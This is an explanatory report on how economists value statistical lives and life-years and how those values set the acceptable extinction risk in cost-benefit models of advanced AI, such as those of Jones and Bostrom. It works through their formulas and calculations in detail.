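# Valuing lives and life-years saved by AI in cost-benefit models of AI risk

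## What do economists mean by the value of a life or a life-year?

Cost-benefit models of AI risk compare the benefits of advanced AI with the risk that it kills everyone. AI might speed up medicine and economic growth, so that people live longer and richer lives. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each published models of how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for these benefits. Longer life is often the largest benefit and early death is the harm, so the models need a common unit for years gained and lives cut short. Economists developed such units long ago for much smaller decisions, such as whether a smokestack filter is worth its price.

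### The value of a statistical life

The standard unit in US regulation is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk. On average, the hazard would kill one of them. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000 to avoid that one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's $1,000 by their 0.0001 risk gives the same figure. The life is "statistical" because nobody can know, even afterwards, which of the 10,000 the money saved.

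*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a public explainer from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. The VSL is again $10 million. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) uses an example in which each person would pay only $10 for the same reduction, which lowers the VSL to $1 million. The accuracy of a VSL estimate therefore depends on how well economists can measure small payments for very small changes in risk.

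The EPA worried that people would mistake the "value of a statistical life" (VSL) for the price of a particular person's life. In 2010 it proposed the term "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, with amounts stated in dollars per person for each one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of dying. A VSL of $10 million would become $10 per person for each such reduction. The change would not have affected the theory or the data, and the old name is still in use.

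An agency estimates how many statistical lives a rule would save and multiplies that number by the VSL, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010) describes. The result can be far larger than everything else in the analysis. When the EPA tightened its standard for fine soot particles in 2024, it expected the change to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. That is about $10 million per death avoided (own calculation: $46 billion ÷ 4,500). The total includes other health effects and is net of costs, so the match with a typical VSL is only rough, but it gives an idea of how much of such a total comes from deaths.

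### Where the estimates come from

Reductions in the risk of death have no listed price, so economists have to infer one. Most of the older estimates come from wages. Some jobs are more dangerous than others, and if employers must pay more to fill them, the extra pay is a price for risk. Researchers collect data on wages and fatal accidents by occupation and industry, adjust for schooling, experience and other factors, and measure the pay difference that remains. If jobs with an additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death pay $1,000 a year more, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million.

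This method draws on choices people have made with real money at stake. But it works only if workers know the risks and can choose among jobs, and many have a poor idea of the risks or few other offers. A wage premium can shrink because employers gain bargaining power, even if workers care just as much about staying alive. Dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty, loud or remote, so it is hard to tell how much of the premium pays for danger alone. People who accept such jobs may mind risk less than most people do, in which case their wages understate what the average person would want. The data also cover people of working age who face sudden accidents, while much of what a medical breakthrough might prevent is slow illness in old age.

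Economists can also estimate the value of a life from purchases of safety products instead of wages. The EPA mentions car safety options and smoke detectors. The price usually sets only a lower bound on what the buyer would pay, since someone who paid $30 for a smoke detector might have paid $200. The detector also protects the house, so the buyer isn't paying only to protect people.

The main alternative is a stated-preference study, in which researchers describe a small reduction in risk to a sample of people and ask what they would pay for it. This works for any kind of death and any age group, including retired people, whom wage data miss. But the payments are hypothetical, and hypothetical payments tend to be higher than real ones. People also handle tiny probabilities badly. Someone might offer $100 to lower a risk by 1 in 100,000 and only $120 to lower it by 2 in 100,000. The first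 answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second implies $6 million, so the result depends on which question the researcher asks.

The White House budget office has endorsed the general approach in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis, which accepts trade-offs between money and risk as the basis for valuing both lives and life-years. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reduction Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2025) proposes that agencies draw on labor-market and stated-preference studies together. Both kinds of study are plentiful. Hubbell and Krupnick cite a 2025 review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that compared 277 studies from 49 countries. They take the long record of publication and expert review as a sign that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable for public policy. That seems a fair reason to use some VSL rather than none, but it is a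 weaker defence of any particular number, because publishing more wage studies does not remove a bias they all share.

### What US agencies use now

The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, effective March 20, 2026. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012. The department has kept the method it adopted in 2013, and the whole increase reflects higher prices and higher real incomes.

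The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses nearly the same value. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026), issued on March 10, puts the VSL at $14.1 million in 2025 dollars for risks that change in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. HHS started from a literature review it had commissioned, which gave a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, with a midpoint of $9.0 million. Adjusting for inflation and income growth up to 2025 added about 55 percent. The near-agreement between the two departments is weaker evidence for the figure than it appears, because they started from similar values for 2013, $9.2 million and $9.0 million, and both have adjusted for prices and incomes since. The threefold gap between the low and high HHS estimates better reflects how uncertain the value is.

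The EPA recommends valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars (page last updated January 26, 2026) and tells its analysts to adjust that figure to the year of their analysis. Adjusting for inflation alone gives about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars (own calculation: $7.4 million × 313.7 ÷ 201.6, the annual averages of the US consumer price index for 2024 and 2006), and adjusting for income growth would raise it further. Inflation therefore explains most of the gap between $7.4 million and $14.2 million.

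The EPA's evidence is old, though. Its figure comes from a 1997 report to Congress that used 26 studies, 21 of them on wages and five on stated preferences. *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the EPA drew on a review of 22 studies in a 1992 book by the economist Kip Viscusi and has added no new research since 1997. From 2004 the EPA's air office used a lower value, $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, without formal peer review, but the agency later returned to the older one. EPA (2024) concedes in its guidelines that the data are dated and "may rely on obsolete preferences for risk and income."

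An agency can have an official VSL and not use it. Hubbell and Krupnick report that the EPA still applied the VSL to major rules early in Donald Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency released its analysis of a rule on new combustion turbines on January 12, 2026. In that analysis, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting money values on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, the two pollutants behind most of the monetized benefits of many air rules. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It said it would keep counting tons of emissions and would return to money values once it had enough confidence in the modeling. For the turbine rule, the EPA estimated net cost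 savings of $33.8 million to $87.0 million over 2025–2032, at a 3 percent discount rate, but gave no dollar figure for the health effects.

Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), a critical commentary, reports that by August 2026 the EPA had extended the practice to rules on vehicles, power plants and wood products, had applied it to nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide, and had stopped estimating the number of deaths avoided. The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, had said in January that it would still consider lives saved.

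Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had published confidence intervals and sensitivity tests for decades, and that the turbine analysis has about six lines on the uncertainty in costs. They are not neutral (Hubbell led the EPA team that built its software for estimating health benefits), but their point about costs is easy to check and looks right. If an agency leaves out benefits because they are uncertain but still counts uncertain costs, it in effect values those benefits at zero.

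This is little reason to distrust the VSL in a model of AI risk. The EPA listed "mortality valuation" among its uncertainties, but most of its argument is about how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes. Two weeks after the turbine analysis, the EPA still recommended a VSL of $7.4 million on its page on mortality risk.

### From a life to a life-year

The VSL counts each avoided death as one unit, whether the person has sixty years left or six months. That makes it awkward for a model in which AI cures diseases and slows ageing, because people in that model gain time. Analysts usually use the value per statistical life-year (VSLY) instead, which they often derive by dividing a VSL by remaining life expectancy. If the people in the first example have 40 years left on average, their VSLY is $10 million ÷ 40, or $250,000.

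A person who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing 40 years of life gains 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.004 years of life expectancy, or about a day and a half. That works out to the same figure of $250,000 per year.

Dividing the value of a life by the number of remaining years gives the value of each year only if all those years are worth the same. Nobody has measured whether they are. Economists infer the value of a life from payments for small changes in the risk of losing all the remaining years at once, and then divide it evenly among those years.

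An analyst can hold either the value of a life or the value of a life-year constant across ages, but not both. If a year is worth $250,000 for everyone, a 20-year-old with 60 years left has a VSL of $15 million and a 75-year-old with 12 years left has a VSL of $3 million. If the VSL is instead $10 million for everyone, a year is worth about $167,000 to the 20-year-old and $833,000 to the 75-year-old (own calculations from the figures given).

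US agencies have mostly used the same value of a life for people of all ages, as the EPA does. The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance in April 2024 that gave children's lives extra weight. Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew the guidance on February 24, citing weak supporting evidence, legal risk and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify rules. Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg's *CPSC reverses methodology to measure benefits of safety regulations*, a trade-law summary, reports that the commission said the old method double-counted children, and that it has returned to a single VSL for all ages. A model that values AI by the life-years it adds also weights lives by age, often without comment, so saving a child counts for much more than saving a pensioner.

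Discounting changes the result even more. It gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones, by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 percent, a year of life 30 years from now counts for about 0.41 of a year today. HHS therefore divides its VSL by the discounted years a 40-year-old can expect to live, allowing for the chance of dying at each later age. Forty is the average age in the studies behind its VSL.

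| Discount rate | Remaining years at age 40 | Value of one year, from a VSL of $14.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | $346,000 (own calculation: $14.1 million ÷ 40.7) |
| 3 percent | 23.1 | $611,000 (Kearsley) |
| 7 percent | 13.7 | $1,030,000 (Kearsley) |

So the same VSL and the same person can yield a life-year worth from about $350,000 to over $1 million, depending on the discount rate. A higher rate makes each year look more valuable because the total is fixed at $14.1 million and discounting reduces the number of years to divide it among. The $611,000 figure is the value of a year enjoyed now, and later years are worth less. Multiplying it by 40.7 undiscounted years gives $24.9 million (own calculation), well above the VSL it came from. This mistake is easy to make with a published VSLY, and the error grows with the number of years a model adds.

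### Health, hazard and time

A year of life in poor health may be worth less than a year in good health. The quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. HHS calculates that the average 40-year-old American can expect 40.7 more years, or 33.6 QALYs, an average weight of about 0.83 (own calculation: 33.6 ÷ 40.7). The same VSL is spread over fewer QALYs than years, so each QALY is worth more. At a 3 percent discount rate, a QALY is worth $726,000 and an ordinary year $611,000. People have long disputed how to set the weights and whether they treat disabled people fairly.

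Models of longer life usually work through the mortality hazard, m, which is the probability of dying per year. If m stays constant throughout life, life expectancy is 1/m. A hazard of 2.5 percent a year gives 40 years, a hazard of 1 percent gives 100, and halving the hazard doubles life expectancy. This makes m a convenient way to describe what AI might do for medicine. But a constant m is a major simplification because it leaves out aging, and the actual hazard climbs steeply with age.

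Pure time preference (ρ) is the rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. If ρ is 1 percent a year, a good year 50 years from now has about 0.61 of the weight of an equally good year today. Pure time preference is a narrower concept than the 3 percent discount rate in the HHS figures, because a discount rate for money usually also accounts for people growing richer and benefiting less from an extra dollar. Someone can therefore discount future dollars and still set ρ at zero, which means giving future well-being the same weight as present well-being.

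### Small risks and ability to pay

A VSL is a rate for small changes in risk. The EPA says on its website that the figure does not measure what a person or group would pay to prevent a certain death, and that its rules typically change annual risks by no more than 1 in 1,000. Treating the price of risk as constant does little harm for changes that small, but it stops making sense for large ones. At a constant VSL of $10 million, a person would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, $100,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk and $5 million to remove a 1-in-2 risk. Most people do not have $5 million. Even those who do would give up each further dollar more reluctantly as their money ran down, so they would tend to pay less per unit of risk for larger reductions.

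Extrapolating in a straight line from small risks may also give a figure that is far too low, if the figure is meant to be the money a person would accept for taking on a large risk. That compensation tends to rise faster than the risk does, and many people would refuse any amount for certain death, since they could not spend the money. The direction of a model's error therefore depends on whether it uses what people would pay to reduce a risk or what they would accept to take one on. Extinction, in which everyone faces the same death at once, raises difficulties of its own.

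The other limit is that a VSL reflects ability to pay. Someone with a quarter of the income of the people in the first example might offer $250 to remove the same 1-in-10,000 risk, giving a VSL of $2.5 million. That $250 may be a greater sacrifice than the $1,000 was, because it comes out of rent and food, so the lower VSL doesn't show that this person cares less about staying alive.

HHS projects that the VSL will rise with income. It assumes that a 1 percent rise in income raises the VSL by 1 percent (an income elasticity of 1.0) and that real earnings will grow by 1.117 percent a year. Its central VSL therefore rises from $14.0 million in 2025 to $15.6 million in 2035, in constant dollars. Among Americans alive at the same time, agencies use one VSL regardless of income, as the EPA tells its analysts to do. This is a decision about fairness, since the theory of willingness to pay would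 give each income group its own figure. There is no comparable convention across countries, and official VSLs are mostly lower in poorer ones. Using $14 million for each of the world's eight billion people would therefore apply a value based on American incomes to people who mostly earn less.

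## How does the value of a life-year set the AI risk a growth model accepts?

Dollar values of a life-year are awkward to use in a growth model, where incomes may rise many times over. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) therefore values a year of life relative to a person's annual consumption. The working paper later appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

### A year of life as a multiple of consumption

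Jones starts with utility, u(c), a number for how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c in that year. He sets the utility of being dead at zero, so u(c) is also what a person loses by missing the year. Dividing it by marginal utility, u′(c), which is the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption, turns it into money. Dividing again by c turns the money into years of consumption:

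v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, based on a value of a statistical life of $10 million and 40 remaining years. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 times a year's consumption, which he rounds to 6. The ratio can be greater than 1 because the utility of all of a year's consumption is converted to dollars at the value of the last dollar spent, and the first dollars, which buy food and shelter, are worth far more than the last.

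The multiple of 6 depends on dividing the VSL by undiscounted years. Dividing the same $10 million by the 23.1 discounted years that HHS uses for a 40-year-old at a 3 percent rate gives a multiple of about 11 (own calculation: $10 million ÷ 23.1 ÷ $40,000 = 10.8).

Jones then needs a formula for utility. He uses a standard one in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the consumption curvature, which sets how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, and economists call this log utility. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so without the constant ū everyone would be better off dead. The VSL determines how large ū has to be. Putting the formula into the definition of v(c) gives

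v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1 / (1 − γ)

If American consumption today is set to 1 and v(c) is 6, then ū must be 7 when γ is 2 (because 7 − 1 = 6), 6.5 when γ is 3, and 6 with log utility.

For γ above 1, ū is also a ceiling on the utility of a year of life, because the negative term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. At γ = 2, an average American year already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so unlimited wealth could raise it by only a sixth. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead of 6, the average year would have a utility of 12 out of a possible 13, and unlimited wealth could raise it by only a twelfth.

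### How long to run the AI

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years to run an AI that each year raises consumption by g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and if people survive, they keep their new level of consumption permanently. Another year of AI causes an expected loss of life worth δ × v(c) and adds g in consumption, so society should run the AI until v(c) = g/δ.

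Suppose growth is 10 percent and the annual risk of extinction is 1 percent, so that g/δ is 10. The AI should then run until the value of a life-year has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, this value rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. With γ = 2, consumption has to rise by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk. With γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2 percent.

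If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A life-year is already worth 6 years of consumption, so the AI should never run, even with log utility. This result depends heavily on the assumed value of a life-year. If it were only 4 years of consumption, the log-utility society would run the same AI for 10 years and accept a cumulative risk of 18 percent (own calculation: log c = 5 − 4 = 1, reached after 10 years at 10 percent growth, and 1 − e^(−0.02 × 10) = 0.18).

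Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up." The 10 percent growth rate is also an assumption, and a generous one, since US growth has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years.

### Welfare with and without AI

The second model avoids guessing the risk. Jones works out how good the future would be with and without AI and then solves for the extinction risk that would make the two equally attractive. He adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year, with later years counting for less. If the starting population and starting consumption both count as 1, total welfare is

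U(g, m) = ū / (ρ − b + m) − [1 / (γ − 1)] / (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)

where g is the growth rate, m the mortality hazard, ρ the rate of pure time preference and b the birth rate. The first term is what the future would be worth if every year of life were as good as the ceiling allows. The second subtracts the shortfall from that ceiling, which gets smaller when consumption grows faster.

Extinction is a one-time risk at the moment of adoption. If everyone dies, welfare is zero, so adopting AI is worth (1 − risk) × U(AI). The risk cutoff is therefore

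1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and mortality is 1 percent a year, for a life expectancy of 100. With AI, growth is 10 percent and mortality either stays the same or falls to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy to 200. For γ = 2 and halved mortality, the calculation fits on three lines:

- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325
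- With AI: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458
- Risk cutoff: 1 − 325/458 = 29.0 percent

Jones also considers an AI that delivers infinite consumption immediately, which he calls a singularity. His cutoffs are:

| Consumption curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, halved mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
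| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, infinite consumption is only slightly better than 10 percent growth, because utility has an upper bound and we are already most of the way to it. At γ = 1 or below, utility has no upper bound, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of the economics literature uses a γ above 1.

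Longer life raises the cutoff far more than faster growth does. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the cutoff at γ = 2 would still be 25.8 percent (own calculation: 7/0.015 − 1/0.035 = 438.1, and 1 − 325/438.1 = 0.258).

Halving mortality has this effect because, like extinction risk, it changes how many years people live. With 1 percent mortality and 1 percent net discounting, the future holds 1/0.02 = 50 discounted life-years for each person alive today. With 0.5 percent mortality, it holds 1/0.015 = 66.7. A 75 percent chance of 66.7 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 25 percent, whatever each year is worth. Extra consumption helps only by making each year better, and the value of each year is already close to the formula's maximum.

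The value of a life-year therefore matters a great deal in one half of Jones's table and very little in the other. Halving or doubling it at γ = 2 changes the cutoffs as follows:

| Value of a life-year, v(c) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7% | 32.2% |
| 6 (Jones) | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 12 | 2.6% | 27.2% |

The rows for 3 and 12 are this report's calculations, using Jones's formula and his other inputs with ū set to 4 and 13. A fourfold difference in the value of a life-year changes the acceptable risk by a factor of more than three if AI only makes people richer, but by five percentage points if AI also halves mortality. In the second case, the assumed fall in mortality matters much more, so better estimates of the VSL would do little to settle the acceptable risk.

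In the formula, Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and part of the gain goes to additional people instead of longer lives for those already here. He checks this with an example in which the number of births each year is constant and the future is not discounted. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The large cutoffs therefore don't require endless population growth, but they do require counting the lives of people who do not yet exist. In a variant with much less discounting, the cutoffs rise above 90 percent.

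The 29 percent figure applies to one set of assumed benefits and is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. Jones does not claim that AI will halve mortality or raise growth to 10 percent. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

### Growth without AI, pauses and population

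In Jones's simple model, consumption stops growing once the AI is turned off. This overstates the benefit of AI, because economies also grow without it. Houlden's (2024) post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds 2 percent growth in years without AI and spreads the extinction risk over time. In the case closest to log utility, with 10 percent growth under AI and a 1 percent annual extinction risk, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

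With more curvature, the AI should not run at all, as a rough check at γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate shows. The future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 3.25 years. A year of AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth, because 2 of the 10 would have come anyway. A permanent 1 percent rise in consumption is worth 0.25 years of consumption, so the AI brings 8 × 0.25 = 2 years, less than the expected loss (own calculation). If AI raised growth to 30 percent, subtracting the 2 points that would have come anyway would matter much less, and Houlden finds only modest changes in such cases.

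He also considers a six-month pause for safety research, which he assumes would cut the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases the pause lowers welfare because it delays growth. It helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The best case adds 3.27 percent to the discounted value of the future, while losses are around 0.4 percent. In August 2025 he reported an error in another table, which covered the best length for a pause. His code had stopped at local optima and missed worthwhile pauses, so the original post was too pessimistic about pausing. None of these extensions includes lower mortality, so they apply to the growth-only half of Jones's results.

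Houlden also reports a doubt, which he credits to the economist Philip Trammell, about whether the ceiling is fixed. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines and electronics that no fortune could have bought a thousand years ago. If new products keep expanding what wealth can buy, ū should rise over time, and Jones's cutoffs for growth at γ = 2 and 3 are too low. I doubt a VSL could settle this, since it comes from people choosing among the products that exist now.

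The pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, finds it odd that an AI could double lifespans without changing the birth rate. The post replaces births and deaths with a single population growth rate, which AI raises from 1 to 2 percent. In the infinite-consumption case, this change raises the accepted risk from 30 to 52 percent. The accepted risk rises linearly with population growth, so fast enough growth would justify near-certain extinction, and a society that applied the rule repeatedly would eventually die out.

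To avoid this, harsimony gives each additional person less weight as the population grows. Using the logarithm of population lowers the accepted risk to 36 percent, and a steeper decline lowers it to 8 percent. The 36 percent figure depends on setting today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people already alive get no weight of their own. The logarithm of eight billion is about 22.8, and 2 percent growth adds just 0.02 to it each year (own calculation), so with the real population the extra growth would add almost nothing. The exercise still tests Jones's main result, because lower mortality enters his formula only through the size of the population, and the cutoff of 25 to 30 percent assumes that a population twice as large is twice as valuable.

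### Later responses

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari (2023), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the curvature of utility, γ, in Jones's framework. The slides are dated 2023, but Jones released the paper they discuss in 2025. In the framework, the income elasticity of the VSL equals γ + 1/v(c). Studies put that elasticity between about 0.5 and 1, which implies a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8 when v(c) is 6. With γ that low, utility has no upper bound, and very large risks become acceptable in exchange for growth. At γ = 2, the formula implies an elasticity of about 2.2 (own calculation: 2 + 1/6), more than twice the 1.0 that HHS assumes. Jones's cautious results for growth alone therefore depend on a γ that is hard to reconcile with evidence on how the VSL varies with income.

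Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result than Jones with a similar model. In their April 2026 version, a benevolent planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction to raise growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent a year. This assumes a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and a 3 percent discount rate. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table and discussion support the higher figure.) They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

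Most of the gap comes from the value of a life-year. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum and set utility to zero at that minimum, rather than matching their model to a VSL. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum (own calculation, solving their welfare formulas for the starting consumption that gives 0.28 percent). At US consumption levels, a person could then survive on about a dollar a year. This ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's figure of $40,000 for annual consumption, that is about $17 million for one year of life, more than the $14.2 million the Department of Transportation uses for a whole statistical life.

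Their value of a life-year also rises steeply with curvature, because they keep starting consumption fixed. Jones instead adjusts ū so that a life-year is always worth 6. The difference is enormous:

| Curvature | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | Implied v(c) | Cutoff with v(c) = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 47,000 | 8% |

The last two columns were calculated for this report using their growth rates and a 3 percent discount rate. For a curvature of 1.5, setting v(c) to 6 makes ū equal to 8. Welfare is then 8/0.03 − 2/0.03875 = 215.1 without AI and 8/0.03 − 2/0.18 = 255.6 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 215.1/255.6, or about 16 percent. Their finding that almost no risk is tolerable depends on a value of life far above anything in the VSL literature. Their call for more safety spending could still be justified with a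 cutoff of 16 percent, since some experts they cite put the risk higher.

Growiec and Prettner's baseline leaves out longer lives. When discussing extensions, they agree that lower mortality would favor adopting AI, but they treat this as a lower risk of human extinction from other causes, such as asteroids or pandemics. Because that risk is tiny, they conclude that reducing it could not compensate for the danger from AI. Jones's 1 percent mortality hazard covers ordinary deaths, and halving it would be a much larger benefit than eliminating the risk of an asteroid strike. Growiec and Prettner do not address that larger benefit in their discussion.

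*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a broader objection. It calls models like Jones's indispensable but argues that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. In Jones's formula, two people with the same consumption have equally good years whatever else happens to them, so the formula would rate an AI that made people rich and idle as highly as one that made them rich and fulfilled.

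*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies the trade-off without putting a value on life. It models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and the development of stronger AI. In one scenario, doing safety research before development lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which need not kill everyone. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately. This avoids any dispute over v(c), but a regulator must still decide how much service is worth giving up for each percentage point reduction in risk.

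## What happens when a model counts life-years instead of money?

Once AI lengthens lives in Jones's model, the money value of a life-year has little effect on the acceptable risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves money out. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (loosely, an AI far more capable than any human) if they want to live as many years as possible on average. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Not launching it isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

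### Now or never

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. He takes global life expectancy at birth, about 73, subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, and rounds the result. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 percent. A person who faced a 0.07 percent risk every year would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom calls his figure conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too.

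Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today, with a probability x that everyone dies at once, and never launching it. Launching gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent

At a 97 percent risk, the remaining 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years still gives an expected 42 years of life. If life expectancy rises only to 60 years, the risk cutoff drops to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent.

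The cutoff is 1 − m₁/m₀, where m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch and m₁ is the hazard after it. Bostrom's full version also includes weights for quality of life. If mortality halves, as in Jones's example, the cutoff is 50 percent. This is about twice the cutoff that longer life alone gives in Jones's model, because Jones discounts the future and this rule does not.

The 97 percent figure applies only if waiting is impossible or useless. Someone who could have the same operation at a much lower risk in ten years would be foolish to have it today with a 97 percent chance of dying.

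### Adding the option to wait

Bostrom's timing model lets the risk fall as safety research advances. If superintelligence launches in t years, a person can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ × e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. It is zero if the launch is immediate and approaches 40 as the launch date gets later. In the second term, e^(−m₀t) is the chance of still being alive at the launch. The bracket is the chance that the launch doesn't kill everyone, where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it declines. The last factor, 1/m₁, is survivors' life expectancy after the launch, which is 1,400 years.

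Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then r = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.1054, m₀ = 1/40 = 0.025 and m₁ = 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007.

- Inside the logarithm: 0.5 × 0.1304 / 0.0243 = 2.68
- Its logarithm: 0.987
- Best wait: 0.987 / 0.1054 = 9.4 years

If the initial risk is 20 percent instead, the best wait is about eight months.

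When the risk is 50 percent, delaying the launch by a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year. Since the launch would have gone well half the time, this reduces their chance of benefiting from it by 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly worth it. As the risk falls, the gain from another year shrinks and the loss grows, until the two roughly balance at a risk of 18.6 percent. People should launch at that point, whatever the initial risk was. Starting from 50 percent, the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 to about 910 years (own calculations from the formula).

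The exact launch date has little effect on life expectancy. Launching after 5 or 15 years instead of 9.4 would still give a life expectancy of about 875 years. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the eight-month wait adds only ten months to a life expectancy of 1,120 years (own calculations).

The rate of safety progress matters far more:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
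|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are from Bostrom, and the second column is this report's own calculation, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The longest waits occur at intermediate rates of safety progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is slow and can be short when it is fast. The 97 percent cutoff holds only in the top row, where safety research achieves nothing.

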